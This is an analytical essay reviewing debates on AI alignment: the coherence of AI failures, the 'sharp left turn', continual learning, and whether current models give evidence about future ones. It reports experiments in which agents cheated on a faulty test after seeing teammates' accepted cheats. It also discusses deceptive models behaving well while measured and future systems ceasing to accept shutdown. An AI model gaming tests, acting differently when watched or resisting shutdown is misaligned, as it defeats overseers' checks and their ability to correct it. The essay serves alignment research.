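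"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One example in its summary is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The paper makes an exception for goals that developers specify badly in training, which a more capable model might pursue more consistently.

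The work builds on an informal 2023 survey by its co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He asked one group of scientists he knew to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent. But people may just find it harder to tell what a more intelligent entity is trying to do, and the scientists disagreed widely about coherence.

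RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. The score doesn't depend on how large the error is. A model that almost never errs could score close to 1, or almost entirely incoherent, if its few mistakes were random, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. A small model that consistently gets physics wrong has a bias, but it isn't pursuing a rival goal. A deceptive model would also behave well while it was being measured.

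Other critics added that being unpredictable is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses each move a third of the time, and the measure could count this as noise. Another critic questioned the comparison of long and short attempts, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible, and this effect may come from the questions rather than the models.

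A co-author of the study replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. The co-author suggested a name like "consistency of errors across samples" instead. The study did not measure whether a model's errors within a single attempt fit together, which is the most important gap for Soares's argument. If ten copies of an agent each adopted a different wrong goal and pursued it skilfully for a week, their errors would be highly incoherent by this measure, but every copy would be dangerous.

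A defender of the study gave a partial answer, arguing that an AI with excellent general skills and the wrong goal, as Soares predicts, should usually know the best move toward that goal and make it every time. Its failures should therefore be consistent. An AI that picked goals at random would be likely to switch goals and undo its own work, so random failures count somewhat against Soares. But a scaffold can preserve a randomly chosen goal by recording it in the notes, and the defender considered the evidence extremely weak in any case. The models in the study are also more than a year old, and newer models can complete much longer tasks. The result gives the simulator objection some support for the systems of 2025, but very little for systems that can take the sharp left turn.

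### The same model among other agents

A faulty test can distinguish a model whose goal is to follow instructions from one whose goal is to pass. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed them not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. Each agent had five tools and up to 20 tool calls. Some could also open a shared record of their teammates' work.

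Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, how agents behaved depended heavily on what was in the record. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. The rate was 94 per cent among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work. The weights and the rule were the same throughout. A warning from an honest agent could reverse the effect if it came before the cheat was accepted. In one experiment, a single unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two.

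This is much what we would expect from janus's account, in which the text in front of the model determines how it behaves. The habit also seemed to last only while that text was in the context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

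But a stable aim could produce some of the same behaviour. The agents may have wanted acceptance all along and learned from the record what would earn it. In one comparison, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated when they worked in a team with an empty record and didn't see that sentence. However, 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, which is harder to explain as an attempt to gain acceptance. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the record partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of a method that passes.

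Claude Opus 5.5 departed from the pattern by reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. At least on this kind of task, a model can behave consistently even when its context encourages it to do otherwise, so sensitivity to context is not a fixed property of language models. This weakens the strong version of the simulator objection, although the stable behaviour here was good.

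The weights stayed fixed in all these experiments, so each new conversation began from the same model. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat would do lasting damage if it entered a shared memory or later training data.

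## Whether a new way of learning would bring the turn

Vaid's agents could keep what they learned only in their notes, because their weights never changed. Soares can reply that his prediction was about a later system. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes says he thinks that system will be capable of open-ended autonomous learning, and he equates the turn with the start of such learning. An AI that learns this way keeps extending its own knowledge without new training data or human help. If he is right, we may learn little about such an AI from the goals that today's models have or lack.

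### Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

Byrnes imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, although nobody gave them any new information. He thinks this kind of progress has three ingredients:

1. **Generation.** They come up with many ideas.
2. **Selection.** They keep the ideas that work and drop the rest.
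3. **Accumulation.** They build new ideas on the ones they kept, with no limit to how far this can go.

AI can already do this where something outside it judges the results perfectly. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, had a built-in simulator that recognised checkmate. In mathematics, the program Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. But people developed mathematics without Lean. They relied on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know, which improves with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers. In science, he says, new evidence is the fuel, but discernment is "the engine and steering wheel". Discernment also works in law, military strategy and business, where no perfect checker exists.

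Byrnes granted that the models of early 2025 had some discernment, since they could give a decent opinion on whether an idea made sense. But he argued that their judgements didn't accumulate. A person who realises that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and a healthy science removes it from the textbooks. A model could build on its own conclusions only within its context window (the text it can read at once) or when developers retrained it.

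Autonomous learning matters for alignment because it gives a system ideas and options that nobody could include in its tests. An AI that runs a company has to keep working out new things in new fields. Byrnes compares the possible change in its motives to how a person's values shift over decades, and we can't learn much about that shift by watching the person answer one question.

This way of learning might also create the agency that language models lack. According to Byrnes, Soares argued in a 2023 discussion with Holden Karnofsky, who also writes on AI risk, that a system can't learn this way without thinking about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider what it is trying to do. Byrnes isn't sure he agrees, because a system might use all three ingredients to work on protein folding and never apply them to its own motives.

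Byrnes takes no position on what will bring the change. It could be a new algorithm, as different from language models as those are from game-playing programs, or a smaller change in training, like the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1. He doubts that making existing systems bigger would be enough. He would bet that the transition will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time.

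### Learning without new weights

Krakovna and colleagues had already listed several ways a system might learn outside the training process, much as human culture develops outside genetic evolution and far faster than it. A system might write documents to itself, or search for prompts that improve its own work. Developers might give it a memory, and its knowledge might grow past a critical point at which alignment methods stop working. Withholding memory might not prevent this, because the system's outputs can change the world and so affect its later inputs. Training might also produce a general method of learning that replaces a collection of specialised tricks. Or a single text, such as an explanation of step-by-step reasoning, might make the system's thinking so much more efficient that it could do a week's thinking with the computation it previously needed for a day's.

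Some of these already exist in milder forms, such as agents that keep notes and models that reason step by step. Whether they could ever bring about the turn depends on how much a model can learn while its weights stay fixed, and Byrnes thinks it can't learn much. He predicts that a language model trained only on text with no trace of linear algebra, then given several textbooks on the subject, could not go on to make progress in the field. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices, and the model has only a fixed number of layers to process its text for each token it writes. Since its weights don't change the way a student's brain does over weeks of study, it has to process the same unfamiliar textbooks, plus its own notes, for every token.

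One critic answered that a model could write more useful notes. It could explain matrices in a way that suits how its own early layers read text, giving later steps a better starting point, and reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations. The critic conceded that this might be messy and very inefficient, but human progress in linear algebra was too. Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment. His argument makes it doubtful that notes alone could support centuries of new science, but a system might become dangerous well before it needed to learn that much.

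### What models could retain in 2026

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, written in 2026, found that no leading model could yet update its weights to store what it learned while in use. Products kept a memory of their users by summarising old conversations and inserting the summary into new ones. This requires some judgement about which notes matter. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. The article predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make this sort of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

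Researchers have made smaller models that do change their weights in use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Titans, a Google design with a memory module that adjusts its own parameters in response to surprising input. The largest version had 760 million parameters, tiny by current standards. A later design called Hope has parts that update at different speeds, so the faster ones can capture new information and the slower ones can keep it. In one experiment, models learned Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few written texts. Models that relied only on their context lost most of the first language when they learned the second, while the best version with Hope's memory system retained nearly all of it. Such designs are expensive to offer to millions of people because each user would need a separate set of changing weights.

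According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected the problem of continual learning to hold AI back for years, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In July 2026, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues wrote in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field still largely treated the problem as one of managing context. On the public evidence, Byrnes's third ingredient was still mostly missing from individual models well into 2026.

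### Do proofs checked in Lean meet Byrnes's conditions?

Byrnes remarked in his review that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own, though he acknowledged that this might already be out of date. In August 2026, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reported results that included a new lower bound for multicolour Ramsey numbers, which concern the patterns that must appear in any large enough network. The proofs came with versions in Lean.

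A model that proves such results clearly generates ideas. Lean does the final selection, but it can't identify which half-formed ideas are worth pursuing, so the model presumably has some discernment too. Google's Aletheia system also includes a component that checks ordinary mathematical writing without Lean, although such checkers have missed many errors. Accumulation is weaker because, although later work can build on a finished proof, the model that found it doesn't retain the result in its next conversation unless someone supplies it or retrains the model. People also choose the problems and check that the formal statement means what they intended.

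Byrnes allows selection to come entirely from outside evidence, so systems that rely on Lean can still qualify. He accepted that AI with a proof assistant could do open-ended learning in mathematics. The proofs fit his account, but they don't show whether AI can do the same in fields that have nothing like Lean.

AI research is an intermediate case, because researchers can test many ideas by experiment. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude generates ideas, experiments help select them, and the next model's weights preserve the results. Anthropic and its models together therefore have all three ingredients, though people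 still supervise the process.

Byrnes would not call AI that builds better AI autonomous learning. He compares it to early humans breeding cleverer descendants, whereas real humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains. Soares says that an AI improving itself is only one possible route to the turn. But a successor that Claude helped to build could have abilities and options that no earlier model had. The practical difference from autonomous learning is that developers get a chance to test the successor before release.

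### What current models can show

Soares named in advance some findings that would not change his mind, including that language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He points out that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this does not make a more intelligent chimpanzee more likely to replace its hunger with a calculated concern for its genes. He expects scores on alignment tests to rise before the turn and to give developers a false sense of security.

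He also said that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his theory, as could AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a turn. He could not specify these thresholds and only hoped to recognise them. Superintelligence without a turn would settle the matter, but too late to be useful. He admitted that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view now will probably still doubt it when it is too late.

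Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, accepts much of the simulator objection. He agrees that language models contain no hidden schemer and that scaling them up a thousandfold would not create one. But he concludes that they can't become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human. In his view, the agency that makes a system dangerous is also what lets it invent whole new fields. He expects companies to look for ways past that limit, and thinks someone may change a design slightly and still consider it a safe language model, without noticing that the change removed what made it safe.

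Ruthenis predicted that language models would not produce stellar scientific discoveries. Models solved open problems in mathematics in 2026, which counts against that prediction, though solving such problems is not quite the same as founding new fields. He could also say that heavy reinforcement learning has changed the systems he was describing. But if that change gave them the agency they had lacked, they are now evidence about how systems with such agency behave.

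Critics objected that this reasoning protects a theory about systems nobody has built. One pointed out that Ruthenis generalises from humans' capacity to scheme, when he could equally have generalised from their tendency to care about each other. To choose between these generalisations, we would need to know which mechanisms humans and future AI share. Ruthenis replied that humans are the only generally intelligent systems we know, so the burden of proof should fall on those who expect AGI to lack humans' dangerous traits.

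Another critic asked how goal-directed a system has to be to reach a given level of ability. Useful language models might have needed drives as strong as a chimpanzee's, but they turned out to be much easier to direct. The critic thought this multiplied the odds that AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous goal-seeking by 1.5 to 2, which would move someone from 50 per cent to between 60 and 67 per cent. That update seems reasonable. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been the most accurate, but mostly stood by it.

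### Correcting alignment between generations

If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can find what went wrong and fix it in the next one. A commenter on Byrnes's review argued this, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that pretraining computation grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. If accuracy means the inverse of error, halving the error would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. The commenter thought that alignment methods that worked on one model would probably work on one 10 per cent more capable.

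Recent progress has been faster than that. Kinniment and colleagues reported that the length of task models can complete doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model would be able to complete tasks about three times as long as one released six months earlier could. That difference may still be small enough for developers to learn from, but they would have only months to do it. The commenter acknowledged that better algorithms, or AI improving itself, could undermine the argument.

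Learning after release would cause a different problem, because a model could change substantially between generations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that the same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training, so new learning could overwrite either. A test passed before release would become less and less informative about the model in use. Developers could restore something like generations by freezing the weights every week and repeating the tests, but only if the tests covered whatever the model had since learned to do.

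Byrnes also discusses the hope that people will stay involved at every step and clarify what they want as new options appear. He approves of using AI this way but doubts it will last, because people are involved today partly to supply the selection and accumulation that models lack.

### What each side should expect to see

Soares should expect alignment scores to keep improving until a system learns well enough in unfamiliar fields, and then expect trained habits, such as accepting shutdown, to fail. Byrnes should expect more surprises the longer a system learns independently, whether or not its abilities jump. Those who rely on gradual progress should expect minor failures before serious ones, and fixes that still work in the next model. Anyone who holds the strong version of the simulator objection should expect a system to take its goals from its prompt even after months of learning,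 and to work just as hard toward the opposite goals if the prompt calls for them.

Good behaviour from today's models is compatible with all of these views. A better test would let a capable system update its weights for months in a field where its work can't be checked automatically, while researchers occasionally reversed its instructions or tried to shut it down. If it kept cooperating when it could resist, that would be much stronger evidence against Soares than any current test score. But he never specified his thresholds, so his defenders would need to say beforehand how capable the system must be for the result to count.
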